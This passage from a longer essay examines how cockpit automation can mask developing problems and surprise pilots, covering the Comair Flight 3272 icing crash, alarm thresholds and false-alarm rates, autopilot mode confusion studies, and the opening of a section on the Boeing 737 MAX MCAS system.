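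Air traffic control asked the crew to slow to 150 knots. They accepted and left the flaps retracted, although most of the company's guidance gave 160 or 170 knots for that configuration. As the aircraft levelled off at 4,000 feet, the controller asked for a left turn, and the pilots selected the new heading. The autopilot could control the aircraft's pitch but not its engine power, so as the turn began it held the altitude by raising the nose while the speed fell. This brought the iced wings closer to a stall.

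The autopilot's designers had limited the bank it could command to about 25 degrees, but the flight recorder shows that the aircraft kept rolling.

| Time relative to autopilot disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 seconds before | The left bank passes 20 degrees, and the autopilot starts turning the control wheel to the right |
| About 8 seconds before | The bank passes 30 degrees, and the wheel passes 10 degrees to the right |
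| 3 seconds before | The captain points out the low speed |
| 0 | The bank passes 45 degrees, and the autopilot disconnects |
| Less than 2 seconds after | The bank reaches about 140 degrees, and the nose is 17 degrees below the horizon |
| 5 seconds after | A recorded voice warns of the bank angle |
| 16 seconds after | The cockpit recording ends |

Everyone on board died. The aircraft had been losing performance for minutes without any obvious change in how it flew, and the NTSB concluded that the pilots might not have noticed because the autopilot was on during a series of turns, descents and speed reductions. In the last 14 seconds, the pilots could have seen the wheel turning right while the aircraft rolled left, and the instruments and selected heading showed that it was in a left turn. But these signs developed gradually and lasted only a short time, and the pilots were busy with the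 falling airspeed. The board did not think the signs were enough to prompt the quick and forceful response needed.

A pilot resting a hand on the wheel would probably have noticed it moving the wrong way. The Delft icing experiment supports this, because pilots with their hands on the column noticed trouble sooner. But the pilot would not have felt how much force the turn required, because the autopilot was supplying it. The board thought that pilots flying manually would probably have noticed the increasing force and changed something, such as their speed, before losing control.

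The handover was as abrupt as the one in the model. The autopilot disconnected at 45 degrees of bank by design, because its sensors become less accurate in extreme attitudes and could give it false information. It was holding the wheel 18 degrees to the right when it disconnected. In less than two seconds the wheel swung to 19 degrees left and the aircraft rolled almost upside down. The pilots began to counter the roll within a second. Simulations after the accident indicated that the pilots could have kept control until just before the disconnection by lowering the nose to reduce the wing's angle to the airflow.

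Unlike in the model, the autopilot in the accident did not keep the aircraft steady to the end. The roll grew beyond what it could correct, and the excessive bank triggered the disconnection. This gave the crew a visible symptom that the model's crew would not have had, but only for a few seconds.

### Warnings that came too late

The aircraft had several warnings, but their thresholds were all wrong for this situation. A chime and a voice announced that the autopilot had disconnected only after it had done so. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated at about the same moment. It was set for a wing without ice, where it would have activated about 8 degrees before the stall. Ice makes a wing stall at a lower angle of attack, and on this flight it had eliminated that margin. The NTSB compared this with the ATR 42 and 72, two other turboprops, on which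 turning on the anti-icing system lowers the stall warning threshold from 12.5 degrees to 7.5.

AlliedSignal, which made the bank warning, originally designed it to sound at 40 degrees, which on Flight 3272 would have been shortly before the autopilot disconnected. The FAA required a change to 50 degrees because it expected too many nuisance warnings when pilots practised steep turns. An FAA official told investigators that nuisance warnings could themselves cause accidents. Because of the change, the warning on Flight 3272 could not sound until after the autopilot had disconnected at 45 degrees.

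AlliedSignal told the board that it could fairly easily give the system two thresholds, perhaps 30 or 35 degrees with the autopilot on and 50 with it off. This would address the FAA's objection. A pilot flying by hand may have a good reason to bank at 40 degrees, but the autopilot never commands much more than 25, so a 40-degree bank with it on is a reliable sign of trouble. On Flight 3272, a warning at 30 degrees would have come about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected. The board concluded that a warning when the aircraft first exceeded the autopilot's bank limit might have allowed the pilots to avoid the upset. That caution seems right, since they would still have had to work out what to do.

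Another EMB-120 crew, on Westair Flight 7233, had a similar encounter and survived. They felt the aircraft shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled back and forth several times and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude before they regained control. Having their hands on the wheel at the handover probably helped. But they had also turned on the boots, and their speed had been low for about three and a half minutes instead of ten seconds, so we can't attribute the difference in outcome to the handover alone.

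The board made two recommendations about autopilots, which match the two sides of the dispute about Norman's thesis. One was to require turboprop crews to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they turn on their anti-icing systems, so that they can feel how the ice affects the plane. The other was to fit airliners with an audible warning for when the bank or pitch exceeds what the autopilot can command.

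The board directed most of its criticism elsewhere. It gave the probable cause as the FAA's failure to set adequate standards for flight in icing, to ensure that airlines adopted an approved procedure for the boots, and to require adequate minimum speeds. It named the crew's decision to fly slowly with the flaps up, and Comair's unclear guidance on speeds, as contributing factors. The EMB-120 had been involved in six earlier icing incidents, and a year before the crash an FAA engineer had drafted a report that listed autopilot use among several concerns. Comair's manuals already warned that an autopilot could mask the effects of ice, but they banned its use only in icing from unusually large droplets, which pilots often cannot distinguish from ordinary icing.

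### What the rules require

For a long time, American guidance on autopilots mainly addressed malfunctions. The NTSB quotes a 1968 circular that allowed a pilot three seconds to act after the aircraft responded to an autopilot failure, or one second during manoeuvres and low approaches. It assumed that at least one pilot was watching the aircraft and autopilot at all times. This guidance is poorly suited to an autopilot that silently compensates for a growing problem, because the autopilot has not failed and the aircraft hardly responds until the end.

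The FAA acknowledged the problems that its own human factors team and the NTSB had raised, and asked an advisory committee to propose changes to the rule on autopilots. The problems included hazardous out-of-trim conditions, in which the controls need a sustained correction to keep the aircraft level or on course. The current text of the rule dates from 2006 and appears as *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. "Flight guidance system" covers the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the displays that guide a pilot flying by hand.

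The rule limits how rough a handover can be. In normal conditions, disconnecting the autopilot may cause no more than a "minor transient", which pilots can easily handle and which does not significantly reduce safety margins. In rare or abnormal conditions, the disturbance may be "significant" and could even cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The rule also requires a means of keeping the aircraft within a safe range of speeds while the system is in use. Flight 3272 rolled from 45 degrees to 140 in under two seconds, which would be hard to reconcile with these limits.

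The rule requires a visual and audible warning only *after* the autopilot disconnects, which Flight 3272 had. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule, makes the case for an earlier warning. Under the heading "bark before bite", it describes autopilots that had operated normally at the limit of their authority for long periods while the crew were unaware of the danger. It recommends that manufacturers provide alerts for conditions that could make manual control exceptionally demanding after the autopilot disconnects.

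The circular gives three situations to consider. A sustained sideways correction may mean that the autopilot is countering uneven ice, fuel or thrust. A sustained pitch correction may mean that the automatic trim, which normally relieves the autopilot of steady loads, has stopped working. A bank or pitch angle beyond the autopilot's own limits may require the pilot to intervene even without either sustained correction. This third situation closely matches the warning the board wanted after Flight 3272. In each case, the alert should come early enough for pilots to disconnect the autopilot themselves, with their hands already on the controls.

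The FAA also prefers the autopilot to stay connected when the aircraft is out of trim, and says it may help the crew considerably in difficult conditions. The board, by contrast, advised crews to hand-fly in all icing. In its circular, the FAA keeps the automation and adds feedback, much as Norman would have wanted, but it also tells manufacturers to address the possibility that the autopilot will mask a hazard. It assumes that crews cannot be relied on to notice an unsafe airspeed just by watching the indicator, and recommends that low-speed alerts have both a sound and a visual signal.

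It does not specify how much correction, and for how long, should trigger an alert, so manufacturers have to choose thresholds that give enough warning without becoming a nuisance. A separate federal rule, quoted by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), covers how alerts reach the crew but not the harder problem of when to issue them. Under that rule, warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, and crews must be able to acknowledge and silence them unless they have to be continuous.

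### The bumpy transfer of control

Woods and Sarter call this kind of handover a bumpy transfer of control. The automation compensates until it nears the limit of its authority, and the crew then take over too late or unprepared, causing large swings in the flight path. Their examples are uneven lift from icing and uneven thrust from engine trouble. Like Norman, they compare the automation with a human colleague, but they add that a colleague does not always have to say anything, because a supervisor in the same room can see someone straining and ask what is wrong. The crew get no similar cue from an autopilot, which looks much the same at 95 percent of its authority as at 5 percent.

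They want crews to be told when the automation is having trouble with a situation, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the end of its range, and when it and a pilot are competing for the same control surface. These conditions are hard to define. Ten degrees of correction may be routine in rough air but alarming in calm air. An alarm with a single threshold ignores this difference, so designers tend to set the threshold either too low, so that the alarm sounds on ordinary flights, or too high, so that it leaves crews no time to act.

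Sounding a tone whenever the automation acts causes a different problem. Some aircraft make a noise whenever the trim is moving. Because an autopilot constantly trims the aircraft as part of its normal work, the noise usually means that nothing unusual is happening, and a pilot has to judge from its length or frequency whether this time is different. It can also start during an emergency, when the crew need to concentrate on something else. Woods and Sarter imagine the reaction as "silence that thing!" They want feedback about unusual effort, and think it would be hard to notice if every action produced a signal.

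They propose that feedback escalate gradually or in stages, becoming stronger or changing in kind as the automation approaches its limit. They do not specify the stages, but the earlier example can illustrate some. The cockpit might always display the autopilot's effort in a form pilots can read at a glance. If the correction stayed above 8 degrees for a minute, a caution could appear. When the predicted time to the limit fell to two minutes, a warning could instruct the pilots to take hold of the controls.

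If a disturbance grew at half a degree a minute, the caution would come about 17 minutes after it began, leaving about 23 minutes before the limit. The crew could use that time to check the fuel and engines, and the later warning would not surprise them. At 5 degrees a minute, the correction would pass 10 degrees before it had been above 8 for a minute, so the crew would get the two-minute warning straight away. A disturbance that grew at the slower rate and levelled off at 15 degrees would produce only the caution, which is a sensible response to a stable but abnormal condition.

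These figures are only illustrative, and Woods and Sarter offered no tested design either. They expected the answers to come from trying out prototypes with crews, varying how strongly a signal attracts attention, when it arrives and how much detail it gives. They also warned against fixing the problem one alarm at a time, since each new signal competes with the others. This competition gets worse as a situation becomes more unusual or urgent, because the demands of monitoring, communicating and directing attention all rise. A warning about the autopilot's effort is therefore likely to arrive when the crew have the least attention to spare.

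### The cost of false alarms

Lowering every alarm threshold gives earlier warnings, but it can backfire when the trouble is rare. Suppose that some kind of dangerous trouble occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, and that an alarm catches 95 percent of these cases and sounds falsely on only 1 percent of normal flights. The crew would still get about 105 false alarms for every correct one.

In a million flights, 100 will have the trouble, and the alarm will sound on 95 of them. It will also sound falsely on 1 percent of the 999,900 normal flights, or 9,999. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9 percent. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year will have about five false alarms a year and can expect a genuine one about once in 21 years.

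Making the alarm more sensitive hardly changes this. Even if it caught every case, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. Reducing false alarms matters much more. If they occurred on 0.1 percent of normal flights, nearly 9 percent of alarms would be genuine. For half of alarms to be genuine, false alarms would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 normal flights. The calculation assumes that each flight has at most one alarm and that the crew have no other evidence. In practice, they may be able to check an alarm against their instruments, but doing so takes attention from other tasks.

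A pilot who has learned that an alarm is nearly always false has good reason to respond slowly or finish another task first, though designers may see this as complacency. Norman complained that single-threshold alarms were too numerous and too unreliable, and he cited Robert Sorkin's article "Why are people turning off our alarms?" The FAA was addressing a real problem when it asked for a later bank warning, but the change left the crew of Flight 3272 without a warning when they needed it.

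Using more information about the situation is often better than moving a threshold up or down. Lowering a single bank threshold from 50 degrees to 35 would give more warning but also cause more false alarms. Applying the lower threshold only when the autopilot is on would avoid most of those false alarms, because the practice turns that worried the FAA would no longer trigger it.

### Likelihood alarms

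An ordinary alarm reduces everything a monitoring system has measured to a yes or a no. In their 1988 paper *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, which Norman also cited, Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed keeping more of that information. A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how likely it is that something is wrong. A low level might mean that trouble is possible and worth checking for when there is time, and a high level that trouble is likely and needs attention now.

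The false alarm example shows how two alarm levels could help. Suppose the evidence is strong on 70 of the 95 flights with genuine alarms, but on only 100 of the 9,999 with false ones. If the system gives those 170 flights a high-level alarm, about 41 percent of high-level alarms will be genuine, and crews will have good reason to act on them immediately. The remaining flights get a low-level alarm, and about 1 in 400 of those is genuine. The system needs no new measurements, only different sounds for weak and strong evidence. However, 25 of the 95 flights with genuine alarms get only the low-level one, which crews will probably learn to put off.

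Sorkin and his colleagues tested the idea by having people do a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signs of a fault. An automated monitor used either colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a fault was. The researchers found that these graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

Later results have been mixed. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe tested student pilots who performed a tracking task and watched for conflicts with other aircraft, and found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one. In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found that participants trusted a likelihood alarm more than a yes-or-no alarm, followed it more often, and did better on both the monitoring task and a second task. Participants did best when they could also check the alerts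 against the underlying data.

These were laboratory tasks in which faults occurred far more often than they do on airline flights, so they cannot show how pilots would respond to a low-level alarm after years of false ones. A crew supervising an autopilot also needs to know more than how likely a fault is. The autopilot can measure its own correction quite accurately, but it is less certain what is causing the correction and how soon the problem will matter. A staged warning based on probability alone would rank an almost certain fuel leak that needs only a small correction above a possible icing problem, even though the crew may have half an hour to respond to the leak and only seconds to respond to the icing.

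## Why do pilots lose track of what the automation is doing?

The crews in the fuel leak and icing cases knew what their autopilots were trying to do, but not how much correction that required. Pilots can also be wrong about what the automation is trying to do. They usually find out when the aircraft does something unexpected or fails to do something they expected, which researchers call an automation surprise.

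### A surprise during a descent

Vertical navigation (VNAV), which controls an airliner's altitude and speed according to the plan in the flight management system, is a common source of surprises. In *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022) draw on earlier work by Duan and Haag to explain how VNAV can stop following part of that plan.

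Before the descent, the computer plots a path based on the expected winds. The crew engage VNAV, and the main flight display shows "VNAV PTH", meaning the aircraft is following the path. A stronger tailwind than expected then moves the aircraft faster over the ground, so it has to descend faster to stay on the path. The automation lets the speed rise to a limit that depends on altitude, and lets the aircraft fly up to 150 feet above the path. If that is not enough, it switches to "VNAV SPD", in which it controls the speed and no longer follows the path.

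For an invented example of how quickly this can matter, suppose the path drops 300 feet per nautical mile. Once the aircraft reaches its speed limit, it covers 5.5 miles and descends 1,500 feet every minute. In that minute the path drops 5.5 × 300 = 1,650 feet, so the aircraft is 150 feet too high and the mode is about to change. If the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate, it will be about 700 feet too high after another 20 miles, where a controller may have required a particular altitude.

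The crew may still believe the aircraft is following the path. On the main display, "PTH" has become "SPD". The unit they use to program the computer also shows "DRAG REQUIRED", but Duan and Haag objected that this message only reacts to the problem instead of predicting it. A crew who miss both signs discover the change when they notice they are too high. They then have to return to the path and control their speed, often close to the airport, and may have to abandon the approach.

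Woods and Sarter describe the same sequence in automation surprises generally. Something causes the crew's understanding to differ from the automation's actual settings. The crew do not notice the mismatch from the displays, and discover it when the aircraft does something they did not expect, such as flying past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

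### Commands and indirect mode changes

The switch from path to speed is an indirect mode change, meaning the automation changed mode without a command immediately before. Some of these changes protect the aircraft, for example from flying too fast. Others carry out an instruction the pilots gave earlier. For example, a pilot may arm the mode that follows the radio glide slope to the runway, and the mode engages some minutes later when the aircraft reaches the glide slope. During an automatic landing, the system goes through several modes, from capturing the glide slope to raising the nose before touchdown and then steering along the runway.

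Automatic mode changes save the crew from commanding every step, but they also mean that a pilot can't keep track of the mode just by remembering the last button pressed. The pilot has to remember what is armed, know the conditions that will trigger it, and notice when they occur.

Pilots' own commands can also surprise them. In a mode error, the pilot gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Pilots also select modes without realising what will follow. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) describes a case in which a crew selected "open descent" when they were already on the glide slope, and the aircraft left the glide slope.

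### Three conditions

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions meet:

- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction
- the users have gaps in their mental models of how it works in different situations
- the automation gives weak feedback about its activities and future behaviour.

The VNAV example has all of these causes. If the mode changed only on command, the crew would know about the change because they had made it. If they understood the rules for leaving the path, they could watch for a tailwind. If the display showed the aircraft's updated predicted position 20 miles ahead, they could see the problem without knowing the rules. Better feedback is therefore one of several ways to prevent the surprise, and Woods and Sarter also recommended simpler modes and more training.

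In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe give evidence of the gaps in mental models. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19 and 86 percent of the answers were complete and correct. Because the pilots were not flying through the events as they explained them, missed displays or a shortage of time are unlikely to account for the wrong answers. Most of these pilots understood some of the automation's behaviour well, and most misunderstood other parts.

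The way airlines trained pilots probably contributed. Instructors told Woods and Sarter that they relied more than anyone liked on teaching recipes, which are fixed sequences of steps. A recipe is quick to learn and works in the situation it was written for, but it doesn't help much when an unexpected wind or a late instruction changes the situation halfway through.

### Studies of pilots at work

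Woods and Sarter based their conclusions on about a decade of their own research, supplemented by other people's surveys and incident studies. In 1992 they published an account of pilots' experiences with the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, based on pilots' reports and on watching crews train for the aircraft. They identified situations in which pilots tended to lose track of what the automation was doing, but they could not tell from this evidence how often that happened or why.

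They built some of those situations into a simulated flight for an experiment published in 1994. Twenty airline pilots flew it while the researchers tested what they knew about the system and whether they could keep track of its modes. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations. In unusual situations with little time, some did not know how the system would behave and some lost track of what it was doing. The experiment therefore found evidence of both poor understanding and poor awareness, but it did not vary the displays or the training to see which made more difference. Their 1995 paper, which set out the idea of the indirect mode change at length, drew on these and related studies and did not report a new experiment.

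Sarter and Woods studied the Airbus A320 to see whether a newer design had solved the problem. They surveyed 167 of its pilots, then had 18 experienced A320 pilots fly a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a whole flight with its radio calls and other duties. The results, published in 1997 and 2000, showed that the automation still surprised pilots, but suggested that the kind of error had changed. On earlier aircraft, pilots often gave the automation a wrong command. On the A320, they seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable on its own. Sarter and Woods thought the aircraft's greater autonomy might explain the change. They did not test the same pilots on both kinds of aircraft, so differences in training or in the scenarios may also have contributed.

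An eye-tracking study that Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published in 2007 gives the most direct evidence about feedback. Twenty experienced pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the flight.

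A more noticeable display might help a pilot who does not see a mode label change. But a pilot who sees "VNAV SPD" and does not know that the aircraft has left its path needs either more knowledge or a display that shows the consequence. The 2007 study found both problems and attributed them to low observability and gaps in understanding. Like the earlier studies, it did not compare crews who had the same training and automation but different displays, so it could not isolate the effect of feedback.

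### Why pilots do not watch the mode display

Pilots have practical reasons for paying little attention to the mode labels. Albano and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Mumaw and others in which pilots spent less than 5 percent of their looking time on the labels, which manufacturers regard as the only reliable source of information about the mode. They also cite a 2001 paper by Polson and Javaux, according to which the pilots had learned to recognise a mode from other signs, such as the throttles moving or the aircraft beginning a turn. The same paper concluded that the pilots were mostly not ignoring company rules on purpose.

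This habit works well when the pilot has just selected a mode and expects those signs, but not after an indirect mode change, when the pilot does not know there is anything to check. Sometimes the aircraft's behavior does not reveal the change either, because a descent at about the same speed and rate looks much the same in either VNAV mode until the altitude is clearly wrong.

Airlines have tried to solve this by telling pilots to call out every mode change. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that this only partly worked. Some airlines considered the callouts a burden and a possible distraction. Several said they had emphasised modes so much that crews paid too little attention to the flight path. Observers on airline flights saw crews announce and check modes correctly and still become confused. The crews who avoided confusion had anticipated what a mode would do and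 had discussed it in more detail than their procedures required. This favours displays that show what the automation will do next over displays that only make the current mode label easier to see. It also shows that well-prepared crews can anticipate some of the automation's behaviour without new displays.

### The escalation principle

Preparation is hardest when a flight stops going to plan. In a 1994 book, Woods, Sarter and two colleagues described the escalation principle: the more trouble there is in the process people are controlling, or the faster events move, the more they have to monitor, communicate and work out. If working with a machine takes effort, much of that effort therefore comes when people are already busiest.

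A late runway change is a typical case. During a routine descent, the crew can let the automation follow a plan they have already checked. When the controller assigns another runway, the crew must find and discuss a new approach, answer the radio, and reprogram the computer. In some reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the working group's main source of incidents, entering a new runway deleted waypoints or altitude limits from the route. The crew then had to check the new plan for missing items while the aircraft was still descending. Both pilots might be looking at the keyboard, with neither watching the flight path.

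Wiener called equipment that behaves like this "clumsy automation". It requires little of the crew when they have time to spare and a great deal when they are busy. The escalation principle also explains why a display that seems adequate in a quiet demonstration can fail in service, when a pilot is busy changing runways.

The Brazilian survey by Albano and colleagues fits this pattern. They asked pilots which phase of flight was most prone to mode confusion. Thirty-six percent chose the approach, 23 percent the go-around (abandoning a landing and climbing away), and 22 percent the descent, while nobody chose cruise. But aircraft also change modes more often near the ground, so the answers do not show whether the confusion comes from the higher workload or the greater number of mode changes.

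### How often surprises happen

Surveys give a rough idea of how common surprises are in airline service, which simulator scenarios cannot show because they are designed to provoke problems. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts questioned a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who had about three surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. At those rates, a pilot would experience such a case less than once every three years.

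Albano and colleagues based their survey on a similar European one. They received 145 responses in 2021, mostly from Boeing 737 pilots, and found an average of 2.01 mode confusions per pilot a year, with a margin of error of 0.40. A third of the pilots had experienced none in the previous year. Asked about their most recent mode confusion, 81 pilots said it had not affected the flight, 40 said they had corrected the vertical path, and 12 reported an unstable approach or a go-around. One reported an accident but gave no details.

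These figures probably leave out some cases, because pilots cannot report confusion they never noticed. The Brazilian pilots were also volunteers, reached through an airline pilots' association and message groups. Even so, the two surveys suggest that surprises are a normal but infrequent part of the job, and that crews usually deal with them before they cause harm.

The Brazilian answers are less helpful about causes. Pilots most often cited high workload and a lack of awareness, with 41 mentions each, followed by fatigue with 31 and poor knowledge of the modes with 30. Unclear information and wrongly displayed information had only 13 mentions combined. This seems to count against the case for feedback, although "lack of awareness" describes the confusion more than it explains it, and a pilot who misses a weak signal may well blame himself. When asked how they had discovered the problem,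 113 pilots said they had noticed it themselves, 24 said a colleague had pointed it out, and only two said they had learned of it from an alert. The survey had no question about whether those who noticed it themselves did so from a display or from the aircraft's behaviour, so it cannot be used to test Woods and Sarter's claim about late discovery.

Researchers also disagree about whether a surprise means the pilot was monitoring poorly. De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation surprise*, compared two models in a field study. One treats a surprise as an individual's failure to monitor well enough. The other treats it as part of sensemaking, in which people continually build an explanation from the available signs and revise it when events stop fitting. Their data fitted the sensemaking model well. On that model, pilots are surprised when a reasonable explanation fails, so giving them earlier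 signs that it is wrong will help more than urging them to pay more attention.

### Accident and incident reports

The working group's 2013 report brought together much more evidence. The FAA and the airline industry had set up the group to update a 1996 study of cockpit automation. Sarter and Woods were members, so the report is not an independent check on their work. The group also included staff from Airbus, Boeing, airlines and pilots' unions, so the report was not written only by critics.

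The group studied 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 pilot reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and noted which problems each involved.

| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents | Pilot reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots were out of the loop | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Displays showed the current state but no trend or future state | 27% | 30% | 4% |
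| Pilots' understanding of the automation was inadequate | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Training was inadequate | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Automation was too complex | 12% | 35% | 6% |

In 12 of the 26 accidents, the automation did something the crew did not expect or could not explain. The percentages do not show how often automation contributes to accidents in general, because the group chose events relevant to managing the flight path. A single event can also appear in several rows.

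Feedback is difficult to separate from the other causes because manual flying errors in the accidents tended to occur together with inadequate training, inadequate understanding and automation whose behaviour was not apparent. Investigators also differ in what they look for, and they can rarely establish what a dead pilot thought the aircraft was doing. The report is also inconsistent, as it lists mode selection errors as a factor in 27 percent of accidents, which would be seven, but elsewhere gives the number identified by investigators as only two.

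The group concluded that mode confusion was still occurring 17 years after the 1996 study identified it, despite changes to displays and training. It recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and in the longer term it wanted manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes and give pilots better feedback about mode changes. These recommendations closely match the three conditions, and feedback is only one part of them.

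Later work suggests that the problem has continued. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), a dissertation from Vienna, analysed 496 pilot reports from 2017 to 2024 that involved automation. The reports included altitude violations, unstable approaches, terrain warnings, programming errors, fading skills and distraction. Because pilots submit them voluntarily, the reports show which problems still occur but not whether those problems have become more or less common.

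An MIT thesis from the same year, Perez Gago's *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, bears more directly on feedback. It examined investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 to see whether crews had responded appropriately when equipment failed. Crews responded better in newer generations of aircraft. They also responded better to hydraulic and electrical failures than crews had in a study of the 1990s, but in both periods they responded poorly when the automatic flight system or the instruments and navigation failed.

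Crews responded better to hydraulic and electrical failures when the cockpit screens showed an alert message, but messages made no substantial difference for failures in automatic flight, instruments and navigation, or fuel. This is probably because a crew can learn most of what they need to know from a message about a failed hydraulic pump, but when a message reports that part of the automatic flight system has failed, they still have to work out what the remaining parts will do and which readings they can trust. The difference supports the idea that feedback has to help people understand and anticipate what the automation does, and it is also evidence that complexity limits what any message can achieve.

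Complexity is also prominent in a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues (2025) of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The lecture slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) list its findings. Changes in the automation's configuration could be hidden from crews or poorly communicated, and it could be unclear which person or system had authority over what. One automated system could hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft reached a state that was harder to recover from. Too many alerts could obscure the signs that the crew needed. Automation could also speed up the events that the crew were trying to understand, adding to the difficulty that the escalation principle describes.

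These findings extend the original diagnosis by Sarter and Woods, who had mostly studied pilots who lost track of automation that was working. In many of the re-analyzed events, the automation was acting on a faulty sensor reading or faulty logic, and the effects spread to other systems. The crew then needed to know both what the automation was doing and what it was basing its actions on. The slides do not give how many of the eighteen events support each finding, so they are better evidence of how such events can unfold than of how often they unfold that way.

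### "Performed as designed"

Manufacturers and others in the industry have often rejected this diagnosis. Woods and Sarter collected some of their replies, mostly in paraphrase. The replies included claims that the equipment had performed as designed, that the crew had behaved erratically, and that the system was logical but certain people did not understand it. Some designers said they had only built what customers asked for, or that air traffic control had not kept up with modern aircraft. At a 1997 conference, Airbus speaker La Burthe blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free aircraft".

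The claim that the equipment performed as designed is often true, and it would be a good reply to a complaint about reliability, but it does not contradict the finding. In the VNAV example, every component works correctly and the crew are still surprised. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that automation can perform as designed and still contribute to a safety event if it does not convey its state and behaviour to the crew. The equipment also does not always perform as designed. In the working group's data, malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents and a factor in 15 percent of the accidents.

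The claim that crews misused the automation is better supported. In 2004, a Pinnacle Airlines jet crashed in Missouri after its crew climbed to 41,000 feet in "vertical speed" mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb. It reached that altitude with dangerously little energy, and the NTSB called the crew's use of the mode a misuse of automation. The working group also found that crews failed to check each other's entries and actions properly in almost 60 percent of the accidents, more than twice the rate observers saw on ordinary flights. Better discipline would probably have prevented some of these accidents regardless of how the displays were designed.

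But calling something misuse does not explain why it happened. In the study by Mauro and colleagues, only 19 percent of answers about an event were complete and correct. When so few answers are right, the fault is more likely to lie in the training, the design or both than in individual pilots. We cannot tell which from the misuse argument. Woods and Sarter did not want to shift the blame from pilots to designers, because they thought designers were responding to pressures of their own, such as cost and compatibility with earlier aircraft.

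The industry's best argument for automation is its safety record. The working group called commercial aviation the safest transport system in the world and gave automated systems part of the credit. One of its examples was US Airways Flight 1549, whose crew ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 with help from a system that keeps the aircraft's angle to the airflow from becoming too high. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations*, a study of American accident records, found that automation problems made no statistically significant contribution to the total number of accidents from 1983 to 1999, whereas mechanical problems did.

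That last result is weaker than it sounds. The study seems to have had only 16 data points, one for each year, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also relied on investigators having recorded automation as a cause. A Flight Safety Foundation study of approaches and landings found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20 percent (about 15) of 76 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 1984 to 1997.

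Automation can prevent many accidents and still cause a few that better communication would have avoided. Woods and Sarter did not claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, and the falling accident rate is good evidence against that claim. The rate also matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing those few accidents. The working group acknowledged that very low accident rates make it hard to justify the cost of further changes.

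Crews also help keep the accident rate low. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of ordinary flights, and nearly all of these flights ended safely. The working group's first finding was that pilots frequently reduce such risks and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so. A low accident rate therefore depends on pilots and automation together, so it cannot show that the automation already gives pilots enough information.

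## What do the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show about silent automation?

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crews received many warnings, but none identified MCAS as the cause. Better feedback would probably have helped them. But MCAS also had too much authority for a system that relied on a single sensor, and switching it off disabled a control the pilots needed.

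### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2020) explains that these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft nears a stall or turns tightly. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that sets the balance between nose up and nose down. Pilots adjust, or trim, the same surface with thumb switches on the control wheel. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface behind the stabiliser.

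MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so the full movement took about 9 seconds. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS responded to normal flight as if the aircraft were about to stall.

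Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches, but releasing the switches reset it. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser by another full increment, wherever the stabiliser already was. Even a brief correction could therefore trigger another full nose-down movement. After several movements that the pilots had not fully corrected, the elevator was no longer strong enough to hold the nose up.

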